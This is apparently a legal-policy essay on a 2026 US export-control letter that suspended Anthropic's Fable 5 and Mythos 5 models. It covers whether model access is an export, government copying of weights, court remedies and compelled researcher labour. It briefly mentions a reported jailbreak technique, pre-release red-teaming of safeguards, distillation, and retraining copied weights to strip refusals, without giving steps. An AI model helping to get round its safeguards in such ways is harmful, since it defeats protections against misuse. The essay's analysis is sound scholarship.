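Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) gives a different account, in which the company had received only verbal evidence of a technique that essentially consisted of asking the model to read a particular body of code and fix its flaws. Anthropic claimed that other public models could do the same, based on its own check of a report that it believed lay behind the order. American and British government testers, outside organisations and its own staff had spent thousands of hours attacking Fable's safeguards before release, and none had found a universal jailbreak, a single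 method that unlocks a wide range of forbidden abilities. Anthropic argued that if one narrow jailbreak justified a recall, no developer could release a new model.

The public evidence does not settle the dispute over how serious the flaw was. Mythos-class models were a real advance in writing exploits, so officials had reason to worry about foreign users getting round the safeguards. But the Commerce Department restricted only one developer, leaving comparable models unrestricted. Defense Secretary Hegseth celebrated the order as proof that the Pentagon had been right to drop Anthropic, which made it easier to suspect that the order was a punishment. Others thought the company had brought the order on itself. *Anthropic disables Fable and Mythos AI models* (Kahn, 2026) quotes a cybersecurity researcher who pointed out that Anthropic had described the technology as dangerous.

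Lutnick lifted the controls in two steps. On 26 June he allowed Anthropic to supply Mythos 5 without a licence to listed organisations and their foreign staff, and to Anthropic's own foreign employees, according to Semafor's *US releases powerful Anthropic model Mythos to some US companies*. Fable 5 remained unavailable. On 30 June he withdrew the controls on both models in a letter described in Cyber Security News' *U.S. Lifts Export Controls on Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* (2026), and Anthropic restored Fable 5 the next day. The Atlantic Council, citing the letter, reports that Anthropic had agreed to look for security risks, report malicious activity and coordinate with the government on future models. Mythos 5 would go only to approved American organisations.

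### Whether using a model is an export

Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) examines the two legal grounds Lutnick cited. The first, a section of the Export Control Reform Act, lets the Commerce Department set interim controls on emerging technology that is essential to national security. The second, a BIS regulation, lets it require a licence where there is an unacceptable risk that an item will reach military-intelligence users in certain countries, including China and Russia.

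The regulation fits the letter badly because it concerns particular users in particular countries, and Lutnick had restricted foreigners everywhere. The law firm accepts that the models' reported hacking abilities gave officials a factual basis for worrying about hostile intelligence services, but it found no precedent for a licence requirement this broad. Four House members, two from each party, raised a problem with the statute in their 18 June letter to Lutnick, *Recent Application of Export Administration Regulations* (2026). They asked whether his department had followed the interagency and public-notice process that the same section of the act sets out for identifying emerging technology. Kessler later said that no interagency review had taken place and that an is-informed letter did not need one.

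The most important legal dispute is over what an AI company exports when a foreigner uses its model. Rozenshtein considers three possible answers: the weights, the model's outputs, and access to the running model.

Weights fit export law best, because anyone who has them and enough computing power can run the model. But customers who use a hosted model never receive the weights, which stay on the company's servers. A control on weights would therefore mainly affect foreign employees who work with the files. Rozenshtein warns that such a control could shut out some of the researchers needed to fix the flaw that worried the government.

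A model's outputs might count as controlled technology, because the regulations define technology to include information necessary for developing or using other controlled items. Instructions for building an attack program could meet that definition. However, Lutnick had restricted the models themselves and had not named any controlled items that their answers might help someone make.

The government's position therefore depended on access counting as an export, and the Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* argues that it probably does not. Under BIS rules, giving technology to a foreigner is a release only if it reveals the technology, and BIS explained in 2016 that merely being able to access technology does not reveal it. Someone who types questions into Fable 5 never sees its weights, architecture or source code. Mayer Brown adds that BIS issued three advisory opinions,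 in 2009, 2011 and 2014, on the basis that using software over the internet is not an export if no technology or source code is transferred. The opinions were still on the BIS website in June 2026.

Congress seemed to share that understanding. In January 2026 the House passed the Remote Access Security Act, which would extend export controls to foreigners' remote use of controlled technology. Mayer Brown takes the bill as a sign that legislators thought BIS lacked this power. This is reasonable but not strong evidence, because one chamber's vote in 2026 shows little about what Congress meant in 2018, and legislators sometimes pass a bill only to remove doubt.

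The government could best reply by pointing to distillation, in which someone asks a model a huge number of questions and trains another model on the answers. If a rival can copy much of a model's ability this way, access to the model does pass on technology. Anthropic would find this hard to deny, because it has accused DeepSeek and other Chinese developers of doing it. The *Harvard Law Review* essay compares distillation to reverse engineering ordinary software. Programmers write source code, which people can read, and computers run object code, which people can barely read. A skilled engineer can work backwards from object code to something like the source, but the regulations do not treat giving object code to a foreigner in the United States as a deemed export. The essay argues that if this laborious method of extraction does not turn access into a release, distillation should not either.

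The comparison helps the company but doesn't settle the case. The exclusion for object code applies only to foreigners inside the United States, and sending object code abroad is an export. Distillation may also recover a model's useful abilities more cheaply than an engineer can rebuild a program. Still, the company's reading of the rules is better, and the government would have to explain why the bureau abandoned its published position in a private letter.

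On 23 June Legion LegalTech, a customer with employees in Canada, asked a federal court in Washington to cancel the order, arguing that it exceeded the statute. The case would have been hard to win even with good arguments, because Congress exempted export-control decisions from the usual procedures for challenging agencies. A plaintiff has to show that officials exceeded their legal powers, not just that they acted unreasonably. Lutnick withdrew the controls a week after the company sued, which left little for a judge to cancel.

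### From a published rule to an unpublished framework

In January 2025, in the last days of the Biden administration, the Commerce Department issued the AI Diffusion Rule, which put the weights of the most powerful closed models on the export-control list for the first time. Companies would have needed a licence to send those weights to much of the world, but they could have read in advance which models the rule covered. In May 2025 the Trump administration announced that it was rescinding the rule, saying it would have stifled American innovation. Officials who wanted to restrict Anthropic's models in 2026 therefore had no listed category to put them in, which helps to explain why they sent a letter to one company.

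On 2 June 2026, Trump set out a voluntary approach in Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026). He told agencies to develop a classified test of models' hacking abilities and to design a framework under which developers could give the government access to the most capable models for up to 30 days before releasing them to other trusted partners. He also stated that nothing in the section containing these instructions authorised mandatory licensing, preclearance or permitting for new AI models.

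Ten days later Lutnick required a licence for two of them. This did not strictly contradict Trump's disclaimer, because the disclaimer limited only what that section of the order authorised, and he preserved the powers that agencies already had by law. But the letter changed what developers could expect if they stayed out of the voluntary system. Kessler told the House committee in July that companies now knew his bureau had "tools at our disposal to limit the dissemination of the models" if they did not follow the path in the order.

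OpenAI followed it, releasing GPT-5.6 to a small group of partners on 26 June at the government's request and describing the limited release as a short-term step. The wider release came after the administration approved it in July, according to the Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*. The Foundation for American Innovation's *What Should Be Done* (2026), published on the day of the limited release, argued that the order was creating an involuntary approval system.

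White House staff went through the finished framework with selected companies on 4 August but did not publish it. *Inside Trump's AI framework* (Axios, 2026) describes its contents, based on accounts from people briefed on the meetings. The framework covers only closed models with state-of-the-art abilities that raise national-security risks, without clearly defining either term. During the 30-day review, the company would limit its employees' access to the model, keep it in a high-security environment and record in detail who used it.

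The framework was still secret on 10 September, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*. On 30 September six companies, including Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, signed a separate White House commitment to independent audits and internal controls (Duball, *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*). On 13 October, Conner (2026), in *The Many Open Questions*, called the result a "de facto" licensing system and complained that outsiders could not tell which models it covered.

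Conner's term describes the practical effect well. No published rule requires developers to submit their models, and refusing would break no known law. But Anthropic had lost its two best products for more than two weeks, and every other developer could see what might happen to it in a dispute with the government.

### Power over exports without a claim of inherent power

When Lutnick restricted Fable 5 and Mythos 5 by letter, he cited a statute and a regulation and did not claim that the president could restrict them on constitutional authority alone. This makes it harder for a later president to argue that he has to act without Congress. That president's lawyers could not easily say that the statutes are too slow, because the letter took effect within hours, without public comment or review by other departments.

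The letter also shows that a government can halt a service at home without legal power over its domestic users. Americans lost Fable 5 only because Anthropic could not tell them apart from foreigners. A developer that could check nationality reliably could comply with the same order by blocking only foreigners. Lawyers began recommending such checks almost at once. Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* advised businesses to find out which of their staff were foreign nationals and which of their systems sent requests to the restricted models. As companies improve their checks, the government could lose much of its power over domestic use.

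If a court decided that access is not an export, the president could claim that his foreign-affairs power lets him stop foreigners from using American models anyway. That claim would be much stronger than a claim that he could seize the company, because he would be regulating dealings with people abroad. But the Export Control Reform Act already covers foreign access to American technology and sets conditions for controlling new technology. If he ignored those conditions, his claim would probably fall into Jackson's lowest category.

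### Taking custody of weights that stay in the country

The 2018 export-control act lets enforcement officers seize controlled items that someone is exporting, or is about to export, in violation of the law. If an engineer tried to board a flight to Beijing with export-controlled model weights on a drive, officers could take the drive. Because the power depends on a violation, it would not cover the copy that the company may lawfully keep on its own servers.

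Officials could have more influence over that copy through licence terms. A developer needs the government's permission to sell abroad or give its foreign researchers access to controlled weights, and officials could require guarded storage, access logs or background checks in return. Few frontier developers could refuse, since they sell worldwide and recruit from many countries. The August framework asks companies to accept similar measures voluntarily. Under either arrangement, the company keeps the files and decides what to do with them.

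A president might argue that seizure is necessary because a foreign intelligence service could break into the company's servers. The danger is real, but the company would be the victim of that crime, and the government usually helps victims protect their property. Trump chose that response on 5 June, when he signed a national-security memorandum directing defence, energy and intelligence officials to work with industry on the security of data centres and advanced AI. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) notes that this work could include sharing information, joint testing and technical support. A court would ask why the president had to take the weights if his officials could help guard them.

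Government custody might make theft easier. The same paper warns that collecting sensitive details about models in federal systems could attract attackers. If officials took a copy of the weights and left the company with its own, thieves could target either one. If officials took every copy, they would shut the company down.

The theft argument also has no natural limit. Foreign governments try to steal chip designs, jet-engine drawings and drug formulas, and the United States restricts exports of many such secrets while leaving them with their owners. If the risk of theft were enough to justify custody, a president could take any of them. The president's lawyers could answer that weights are different because one stolen copy gives the thief a working model, whereas a thief with an engine drawing still has to build the engine. That is a good reason to guard weights more strictly than drawings,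 but it does not explain why the government should take custody of them.

A court would be most likely to accept temporary custody of the weights if officials had specific evidence that an intruder was copying them, or that an insider was about to send them abroad, and the company refused to act. The president could then rely on both the foreign threat and the older rule that officials may take property when the danger is immediate. That could justify holding the files for a few days while the company repaired its security. The justification would end once the weights were safe, and it would never cover running the model for the government's own purposes, because that would not help keep the weights from an adversary.

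## Copying model weights and what a court can undo

When an official copies a company's model weights, the company still has the file, as it would not have a lorry that an official took, and its customers might notice nothing. The company loses only exclusivity, the power to decide who else may have the file. That may be a frontier AI developer's most valuable asset, because anyone with the weights, enough chips and a few skilled engineers can run the model without having paid to train it.

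Copying model weights leaves the developer with the originals, so a president might try to avoid *Youngstown* by claiming that officials who only made a copy had seized nothing. Even if a court rejected that claim, the government might still benefit, because a court can order it to return a steel mill but cannot erase what officials have learned from the copy.

### Weights and code as property

Model weights fit badly into most kinds of intellectual property. Copyright requires a human author, and weights are produced by a mathematical process, as Musser points out in *AI Regulation and the Looming Problem of the Takings Clause* (2026). Patents can cover specific inventions but not abstract ideas, and much of what makes a model good comes from many small improvements in data and technique. That leaves trade secret law, which protects valuable business information only while it stays secret.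 Code written by people qualifies for copyright, but the US Copyright Office's position is that AI output does not. AI now writes most of Anthropic's code, so the company's newer training code may depend on secrecy too.

The main authority on trade secrets as property is *Ruckelshaus v. Monsanto Co.* (1984). A company that wants to sell a pesticide in the United States must give the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) its research on health and safety. Monsanto had spent more than $23.6 million on such research. Congress had allowed the agency to consult one company's data when judging a rival's application and to publish some of the data. Monsanto sued, arguing that this was a taking.

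Justice Harry Blackmun, writing for the U.S. Supreme Court, held that the Fifth Amendment protects a trade secret that state law treats as property. He noted that an owner can sell a trade secret or put it in a trust, and that it passes to the trustee if the owner goes bankrupt. He considered the right to exclude others central to this kind of property, so once others may use the data, the owner "has lost his property interest". Monsanto could still use its research to develop new products, but Blackmun thought this irrelevant, because the secret's value lay in Monsanto's advantage over competitors who lacked it. An AI developer whose weights the government had copied and shared would be in the same position.

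The EPA also argued that the federal statute overrode Monsanto's property rights under state law. Blackmun replied that if a statute could do that, the Takings Clause would have no force. By the same reasoning, a president could not avoid paying compensation by proclaiming that frontier weights belonged to the nation.

But Monsanto won only in part, because the Court considered what the company could reasonably have expected when it submitted each batch of data. Before October 1972, the law did not guarantee applicants confidentiality. From October 1978, it set out how the agency would use their data. The government had guaranteed confidentiality only for data submitted between those dates, so a taking could occur only with that data. A company that voluntarily gives up a secret on known and reasonable terms, in exchange for permission to sell its product, has little ground for complaint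 when the government keeps to those terms.

That part of the decision matters for the government's voluntary testing of models before release. Under *Monsanto*, a developer would have a weak claim if it had accepted terms that let officials keep using the model. Its claim would be much stronger if officials used the model for something it had not agreed to, or took weights it had guarded closely and never submitted to anyone. The testing framework remains unpublished, so outsiders cannot tell what it promises about secrecy.

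The government's best reply is that *Monsanto* involved a benefit to competitors. If the Pentagon copied a model and ran it only on a classified network, no competitor would learn anything, and the company could still sell access to everyone else. The company would answer that the Pentagon is a customer and would not buy access if it had a free copy.

The Supreme Court of Texas' 2021 decision in *Jim Olive Photography v. University of Houston System* supports the government. The university downloaded Jim Olive's professional aerial photograph of the city, removed the copyright notice and used the picture to promote its business college. Olive argued that this was as much a taking as the government's seizure of farmers' raisins, for which the US Supreme Court had required payment in 2015. The Texas court rejected the comparison because the farmers had lost their raisins, whereas Olive could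 still use his picture, license it and sue anyone who copied it. The court assumed for the sake of argument that copyright is property, but held that infringing it does not by itself take it.

The reasoning carries over to weights only while the government keeps its copy secret. Olive kept his copyright after the university published his picture, but publication destroys a trade secret, so if weights leaked from a government network, the company would have no right left to enforce against the public. *Monsanto* is the better guide because it concerned trade secrets and binds every court. But it requires judges to weigh the circumstances, so a court would not necessarily treat every act of copying as a taking.

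### Whether copying counts as seizure

The Court did not decide *Youngstown* under the Takings Clause, so a president might lose the argument about property and still claim that the 1952 ruling does not apply. Black's opinion denied Truman the power to "take possession of private property", and government lawyers could read those words literally. Officials who copy a file do not take possession of the company's servers, direct its staff or interrupt its work.

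The U.S. Supreme Court's main reason for ruling against the steel seizure was that Truman had made law on his own, which the literal reading leaves out. An order to hand over a copy of the weights would have the same fault. Truman's order also barely disturbed physical possession. The companies mainly lost the final say over their own business, just as a company that must share its weights loses the final say over who uses them.

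Courts have had to decide whether copying is a seizure in another setting, because the police copy computers constantly. The Fourth Amendment forbids unreasonable searches and seizures, and the Supreme Court's test for seizing property asks whether officials meaningfully interfered with someone's possession of it. Kerr (2010), in *Fourth Amendment Seizures of Computer Data*, describes the contradictory results:

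- In *Arizona v. Hicks* (1987), an officer wrote down the serial number of a stereo that he suspected was stolen. The Supreme Court held that recording the number seized nothing.
- In *United States v. Gorshkov* (2001), FBI agents downloaded a suspect's files from a remote server. The judge found no seizure, because the files stayed intact and the suspect could still open them.
- In *United States v. Jefferson* (2008), agents searching a congressman's home photographed papers that their warrant arguably did not cover. The judge held that they had seized the information, because he no longer had sole possession of it.

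A similar argument failed in a criminal case in Oregon. A man who had copied a file of passwords from the chipmaker Intel argued that he had not stolen it, because Intel still had the file. According to CYB3RCRIM3's *4th Amendment and Copying Data* (2006), the court found a theft anyway because Intel had lost exclusive possession, but it had to finesse a statute written with physical things in mind.

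Kerr argued in 2005 that copying was not a seizure, but he later changed his mind. He compares police who copy a suspect's drive and leave him the computer with police who take the computer and quickly give him a copy of the drive. Everybody agrees that the police have seized data in the second case, yet in both cases the suspect and the police end up with the files. Kerr concludes that the law should treat data as seized when a person loses exclusive rights to it, not when he loses the machine.

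Under Kerr's test, copying is a seizure when it gives the government information that no official has yet observed. An officer who writes down a number he has just read is only helping his memory, so Kerr does not count that as a seizure. Officials would not have read a trillion weights before copying them, so under this test they would seize the file as soon as they copied it.

Kerr was writing about evidence in criminal cases, and no Supreme Court decision has adopted his test. The Fourth Amendment also does not settle which branch of government may order the copying. But it would usually require a warrant. Judges issue warrants on evidence of a crime, and refusing to sell the Pentagon a model on its preferred terms is not one.

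Congress has also made it a crime, under the Trade Secrets Act, for a federal employee to disclose confidential business information unless the law authorises it. In *Chrysler Corp. v. Brown* (1979), the Supreme Court held that an agency's own regulations can authorise disclosure only if they rest on a grant of power from Congress. The act does not stop an agency from using a secret internally, as Blackmun noted in *Monsanto*. But a president who ordered officials to pass Anthropic's weights to a rival contractor would be ordering something Congress has made a crime, which would put him in Jackson's lowest category.

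### How fast a file can leave

A model with one trillion weights, stored at one byte each, takes up one terabyte, or eight trillion bits. A link that carries 10 billion bits a second would copy it in a little over 13 minutes. Developers of the leading closed models do not publish how large those models are, so the table below also includes a file ten times larger. Some developers deliberately slow outgoing traffic to make theft harder. Anthropic announced in 2025 that it limits how fast data can leave the systems that hold its weights. It did not give a figure, so the table includes a hypothetical limit of 10 million bits a second.

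| Event | Time from the start of the transfer, or from Truman's order |
|---|---|
| One terabyte arrives over a 10-gigabit link | 13 minutes |
| Ten terabytes arrive over the same link | 2 hours 13 minutes |
| One terabyte arrives at 10 megabits a second | 9 days |
| Judge Pine orders Sawyer to give up the mills | 22 days |
| The Supreme Court upholds him | 55 days |

The fast link could have transferred 2,376 copies, one after another, in the 22 days before Pine's injunction. Even the throttled transfer would have finished nearly two weeks before the injunction.

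The arithmetic leaves out the slowest steps, which are finding the files, getting through the company's encryption and persuading or compelling its engineers to help. Security built to stop foreign spies would therefore also give the company's lawyers more time. Officials could shorten the job by carrying away drives. The company's safeguards protect only its own copies, so once a single file reached a government network, the government could make as many more as it liked.

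### What judges could order

The best protection is a temporary restraining order, a short emergency order that a judge can issue within hours to keep things as they are until both sides can be heard. The steel companies sought one on the night Truman announced the seizure, and a judge refused it the next day after weighing the harm on each side. An AI developer would have a better argument because it could show that the harm would be complete before the first full hearing.

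In *Monsanto*, Blackmun wrote that courts may not block a taking for public use that is "duly authorized by law" when the owner can sue for payment afterwards, so the trial judge had been wrong to stop the EPA. Under that rule, if Congress had authorised officials to copy weights, they could copy first and pay later. To use the rule, a president who relied on inherent power would have to establish that his order was lawful, and a judge would have strong reason to examine that question before the copying began.

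A restraining order fails if the company learns of the plan too late. Truman announced his seizure on television and radio, but a president who wanted weights could send officials at night with an order forbidding the company to disclose the seizure. An appeals court can also suspend a restraining order. The appeals court suspended Pine's injunction on the day he issued it, but the steel companies lost nothing permanent because the mills could still be returned when the Supreme Court ruled in June. If an appeals court suspended an order protecting weights for even one afternoon, officials could finish copying them in that time.

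Judges might prefer to appoint a neutral expert to hold an encrypted copy of the weights and divide the key among several people, so that neither the company nor the government could open it alone. This would also address the government's worry that a defiant company might delete a model the country needed. It would not help a president who wanted to use the model at once, and the expert would become an obvious target for thieves.

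A neutral custodian has failed before to keep disputed material from the government. A California court told its clerk to hold two tapes of conversations between Church of Scientology officials and their lawyers until it decided who was entitled to them. The Internal Revenue Service (IRS) served the clerk with a summons, and he let its agents listen to the tapes and make copies. A federal judge then ordered the agency to deposit its copies and notes with the court. The agency later won an order enforcing the summons, and the clerk handed over copies again while the Church was appealing.

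The government then argued that the appeal was pointless because the IRS already had the tapes. A unanimous Supreme Court disagreed in *Church of Scientology v. United States* (1992), according to FindLaw's text of the opinion. Justice John Paul Stevens admitted that no court could "withdraw all knowledge or information" that the agents had gained. But a court could order the government to return or destroy every copy, and that partial remedy was enough for the appeal to continue. By the same reasoning, a president could not end a lawsuit about model weights by finishing the transfer before the judge ruled.

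Stevens's partial remedy would do less to protect an AI developer's secrets than to protect the contents of the Church's two tapes. A weights file shows how its makers built the model, including the number and width of its layers of calculation, and engineers who had studied the file would remember those details. The judge would also have to take officials' word that they had deleted every copy, because classified networks keep backups and the government can refuse to reveal evidence in court if disclosure would endanger national security. The Church had also asked for an order forbidding the IRS to use what it had learned, but the Court did not decide whether a judge could issue one.

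Officials might also have used the weights to build something new, by retraining the model to remove its refusals or by training a smaller model on its answers. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which polices unfair business practices, has handled a similar problem by making companies delete models they built from data they had no right to use. Gesser, Rubin and Gressel trace the practice to a 2019 order against Cambridge Analytica, a political consultancy that had gathered consumers' information without proper notice or consent. The FTC later imposed a similar order on Everalbum, a photo-storage company, over its facial recognition software. Mintz (2024) quotes a proposed settlement with the pharmacy chain Rite Aid that covered any models or algorithms "derived in whole or in part" from customers' images. *Beyond Algorithmic Disgorgement* describes how the remedy has since spread to other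 regulators and private lawsuits, and to cases that don't involve unlawfully collected data.

The legal scholar Daniel Wilf-Townsend objects that the remedy makes little sense for a large language model, because any one batch of unlawful data contributes so little of the model's value. A Jotwell reviewer of his argument worries that measuring each contribution would make the remedy much less useful. Neither problem would arise if officials had retrained a copy of Claude, since nearly all the new version's ability would come from Anthropic's weights. A model that government engineers had trained from scratch after learning from Claude's design would be much harder to judge, because no deletion order could cleanly separate the borrowed ideas from the engineers' own work.

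The FTC's orders also have a weakness as a precedent, because they are orders from the executive branch to private companies, while here a judge would be ordering the executive branch to delete a model that soldiers might already be using. Courts hesitate to give such orders. In *Winter v. Natural Resources Defense Council* (2008), the Supreme Court lifted limits that lower courts had put on the Navy's use of sonar in training, because it gave great weight to officers' judgement that realistic training required it. The government's case for keeping copied weights would therefore be stronger once the military was using them.

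### Payment for an unlawful copy

Black would not leave the steel companies to sue for money, because payment for an unlawful taking was doubtful and their losses were hard to measure. The law on unlawful takings has since changed, though not enough to help in this case. In 2020 the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention halted many evictions during the Covid pandemic. The Supreme Court concluded a year later that the agency had almost certainly exceeded its powers. Landlords claimed compensation, and in 2024 a panel of the Federal Circuit, the appeals court for such claims, let their case go ahead by two votes to one. The full court denied the government's request to reconsider in *Darby Development Company, Inc. v. United States* (2025).

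Judge Raymond Chen agreed with that refusal but thought both sides had a reasonable reading of the older cases. Everyone accepted that the government pays only for takings it authorised. The majority treated an official's action as authorised if he was carrying out an act of Congress in good faith, or acting within the general scope of his duties, even if a court later found his action unlawful. Judge Timothy Dyk, dissenting, would have required actual legal authority and cited more than a century of Supreme Court decisions, including two that Black had cited. The Justice Department later gave up trying to reverse the decision, according to the National Apartment Association's *DOJ Abandons Effort to Reverse Industry’s Moratorium Lawsuit Win*.

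An AI developer would struggle to use even the majority's rule. The CDC at least relied on a statute, whereas a president claiming inherent power would not be carrying out any act of Congress. The landlords' trade association adds that the majority relied on Congress not having explicitly prohibited the order or expressed an intent against it. To win its constitutional case, the developer would want to prove that Congress had refused the president this power, but that proof could defeat its claim for payment.

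Dyk's dissent also shows that recovering money from officials has become harder. In *Mitchell v. Harmony* (1851), a merchant recovered his losses from the officer who took his goods. Congress has since protected federal employees from personal liability for wrongs they commit within the scope of their jobs, and it has barred most claims against the government itself over policy decisions. The developer might therefore have nobody to sue for damages, which is a strong argument for an injunction.

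Measuring the loss would be at least as hard as in 1952. The steel companies could use production figures and prices. Frontier developers sell access to their models but very rarely sell the weights, so there are almost no sales to use in valuing a copy. The right figure would depend on whether the copy stayed secret, how soon a better model replaced it and how much the government would otherwise have paid. The two sides' honest estimates could differ by billions of dollars.

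### Taking two shares instead of the files

A president might avoid these arguments about files by taking control of the company that owns them. Porcaro suggests he might do so cheaply by seizing only the two shares that control Anthropic, one held by a trust and the other by the founders' company.

Porcaro thinks the owners of the ordinary shares would have a surprisingly weak claim, although they may seem to have the strongest grievance because they would hold a company under government control. Anthropic is a public benefit corporation, so its directors may put its stated purpose ahead of profit, and it has warned investors that the trust may use its powers against their financial interests. Investors who bought shares on those terms never had a right to control the company. Porcaro adds that minority shareholders in any company would have a better case if the government closed the business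 than if it kept running it much as before.

The two control shares would still cost the government something, because courts usually base compensation on what the owner has lost, not what the taker has gained. The founders would say that they had lost the power to direct one of the most important companies in the world. They could cite The Volokh Conspiracy's *Bernie Sanders' Dangerous and Unconstitutional Plan to Expropriate AI Firms*, which attacks a different scheme, a bill by Senator Bernie Sanders that would claim 50 per cent of every systemically important AI company (Wu 2026, *Scaling Sovereign Wealth*). The post treats control over the use of property as one of the main parts of ownership and argues that taking a fraction of a company is still a taking. Its example is *Loretto v. Teleprompter* (1982), in which the Supreme Court held that New York had taken property by making a landlord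 accept a cable box on her roof.

The government might like Porcaro's plan because proving a taking does not guarantee a large award. In *Loretto*, the state commission had set a landlord's normal payment at one dollar. No court has had to value a share that gives control of a frontier AI developer but no financial rights. A judge might decide that a willing buyer would pay a very large sum for it, and Porcaro doubts that the price would be zero.

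Porcaro concedes that shareholders would sue, the market would react and engineers might leave. A court can also return shares by correcting a register, which favours the company.

The danger is that, before then, a board controlled by the government could vote to license the weights to the Pentagon and send them the same day. Officials could then say that the company had agreed to hand over its secrets, and under *Monsanto* an owner who does so willingly has little protection. A court could cancel the licence because the directors had never lawfully held their seats, but it would then face the same problem of finding and deleting copies. To keep the share seizure reversible, a judge would have to forbid the new board to move any weights while the case was pending.

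### Whether judges should act sooner

Judges normally avoid constitutional questions until they have to answer them, but Justice Black's two reasons for ruling early in 1952 apply more strongly to copied weights. By his reasoning, the harm to an AI developer justifies an order before the government copies the files, just as the harm to the steel companies justified a ruling before a full trial.

The government would answer that delay could cause irreversible harm too, for example if foreign intruders were already inside the company's network. That is a good reason to let officials guard the servers on site, disconnect them or watch the company's engineers fix the breach, but none of those steps requires copying the weights to a government network. A judge could therefore forbid the government to remove the weights and the company to delete them for a few days without leaving the country exposed.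 The case for acting immediately would be stronger if officials could show that the company itself was about to send the files abroad, but even then they could secure the files without running the model.

How much this protects a developer depends on how much warning it gets. When Hegseth threatened Anthropic in February 2026, he gave it until the end of the week, which was long enough for a judge to hold a hearing. When Lutnick sent his letter in June, the company reportedly had as little as ninety minutes, which would barely have been enough time to find a judge on a Friday evening. A president who gave no warning would have a copy of the weights before anyone could object, and would keep part of its value even if he lost every later ruling.

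Judges could make unlawful copying less useful. They could treat a secret transfer as a reason to doubt the government's account of the emergency, demand sworn statements about where each copy had gone, and punish officials for contempt if those statements proved false. They could also forbid agencies to use or share anything derived from the weights while the case continued, though in the Scientology case Stevens did not decide whether courts have that power. Even so, a developer that sees a seizure coming would do better to ask for a restraining order while it still holds the only copy.

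## Researchers who cannot be seized

A copy of the weights would give the government the developer's existing model, but to build the next one it would need the developer's researchers. A seizure order cannot transfer their knowledge or make them come to work. Truman barely faced this problem in 1952, because the mills' managers and workers were both prepared to keep working.

### What Truman needed from the steel workforce

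Truman did not ask the mills' staff to do anything new, and he did not order anyone to stay in a job. Managers carried on as before. *Executive Order 10340* (1952), in the Truman Library's text, recognised the workers' right to bargain through their union, provided they did not interfere with the running of the plants.

The steelworkers had already postponed their strike several times at the government's request. The union's lawyers told the Supreme Court that the union had waited 99 days, longer than the 80 days a Taft-Hartley injunction could have imposed (Goldberg, Harris and colleagues, 1952, *Brief for the United Steelworkers of America, CIO as Amicus Curiae*). The union believed it still had a legal right to strike but chose not to do so against the government.

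The union also had something to gain from the seizure. On 3 May Truman told both sides at the White House that he would change pay and conditions himself unless they reached agreement, and the union's lawyers reported the first real signs of a settlement. That afternoon the Supreme Court barred Sawyer from changing the terms without the companies' consent while the case was pending, and the talks ended the next day without a deal.

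An AI developer's researchers would have no wage claim that a seizure could help them win, so their reaction would depend on why the president seized the company. Some who worry about the pace of AI development might welcome a government that promised to slow it down. Some of the same people would probably resign if he seized the company to make a model comply with requests it refuses.

### What a developer loses when people leave

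The fullest account of this problem is an analysis by one practitioner, jhallard, who argues that a handful of researchers make the difference between a leading developer and an average one. They specialise in different parts of the work, such as a model's architecture or the numerical stability of training, so one cannot easily replace another. A researcher at the 99th percentile might earn 50 times as much as one at the 75th.

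Money alone may not rebuild a team. Meta hired top researchers from OpenAI and Google DeepMind with pay packages worth tens of millions of dollars, but in early 2026 jhallard judged that Meta had still not regained its place among the leading developers. Many of the most valuable researchers are already rich and care more about the company's mission or the problems they work on than about money.

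The essay imagines what would follow if the government forced Anthropic to deliver a version of Claude without its refusals:

1. Nobody resigns at first, but people stop working late and start writing documents to protect themselves. The new version takes twice as long as usual.
2. Three or four senior people leave within a month, probably starting with researchers who work on making models behave as intended. Their colleagues have to take over systems they do not fully understand, which slows other projects too.
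3. Investors mark the company down, its shares lose value, and the employees who joined for the money also leave. The government ends up controlling a company that is no longer at the frontier.

OpenAI's history is evidence for and against this sequence. Several of its senior staff left to found Anthropic after disagreements over safety, yet OpenAI stayed at the frontier, so a developer can survive the loss of important people. But when OpenAI's board dismissed its chief executive, Sam Altman, in November 2023, more than 700 of roughly 770 employees threatened to move to Microsoft, and Altman was back within five days. The employees had a job offer from Microsoft and wanted to protect a planned share sale, so they were not acting on principle alone. Even so, the episode suggests that a government-appointed board could have full control of a developer's decisions and still lose its staff.

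### Forcing people to work

The Thirteenth Amendment, ratified in 1865, bans slavery and involuntary servitude except as punishment for a crime. In *Bailey v. Alabama* (1911), the Supreme Court struck down a state law that in effect made it a crime to quit a job after taking an advance on wages. By the same reasoning, the government could not prosecute an AI researcher for resigning after accepting a large retention bonus, though the company might sue to recover the money.

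*United States v. Kozminski* (1988) concerned two men with intellectual disabilities whom a family had kept at work on a Michigan farm. The Court defined involuntary servitude, for criminal cases, as work compelled by physical force, legal coercion or the threat of either. An order that threatened engineers with prison unless they reported for work would be legal coercion of this kind.

The Court has allowed exceptions to the Thirteenth Amendment's ban on involuntary servitude for duties that people owe to the state. OnLabor's *When Is Forced Labor Consistent with the General Basic System* discusses compulsory work on public roads, military service and jury service. The military exception comes from the *Selective Draft Law Cases* (1918), which unanimously upheld the First World War draft. A writer on The Volokh Conspiracy thinks that decision was wrong, because the amendment's only exception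 is for criminal punishment, but accepts that lower courts have to follow it.

That exception would help a president only if Congress acted first. The Constitution gives Congress the power to raise armies, and the 1918 decision upheld an act of Congress. Congress let the general power to draft people lapse in 1973, although men must still register. It could pass a new draft aimed at a profession, as it did in 1950 to get doctors and dentists for the Korean War. The current registration law exempts foreigners on temporary work visas, so a draft on the same terms would miss some of the researchers the government most wanted.

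The existing powers over industry do not extend to the workforce. *Priority in contracts and orders*, the section of the U.S. Code containing the DPA's main power to compel companies, lets the president put defence contracts first but excludes "contracts of employment". Congress wrote that exclusion into the original act in 1950. A DPA order could therefore oblige Anthropic to supply a model without obliging any engineer to work on it. If the president tried to compel the engineers, the exclusion would help them argue that he was acting against the will of Congress, the lowest of Jackson's categories of presidential power.

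Courts can order strikers back to work in some labour disputes, and Chan Robles' *Situations in Which the Amendment Is Inapplicable* notes that such orders do not violate the Thirteenth Amendment. But the Taft-Hartley Act, which authorises the best-known of these orders, provides that it does not make it illegal for an individual to quit. The Act might therefore stop researchers from striking together over their contracts, but not from resigning individually.

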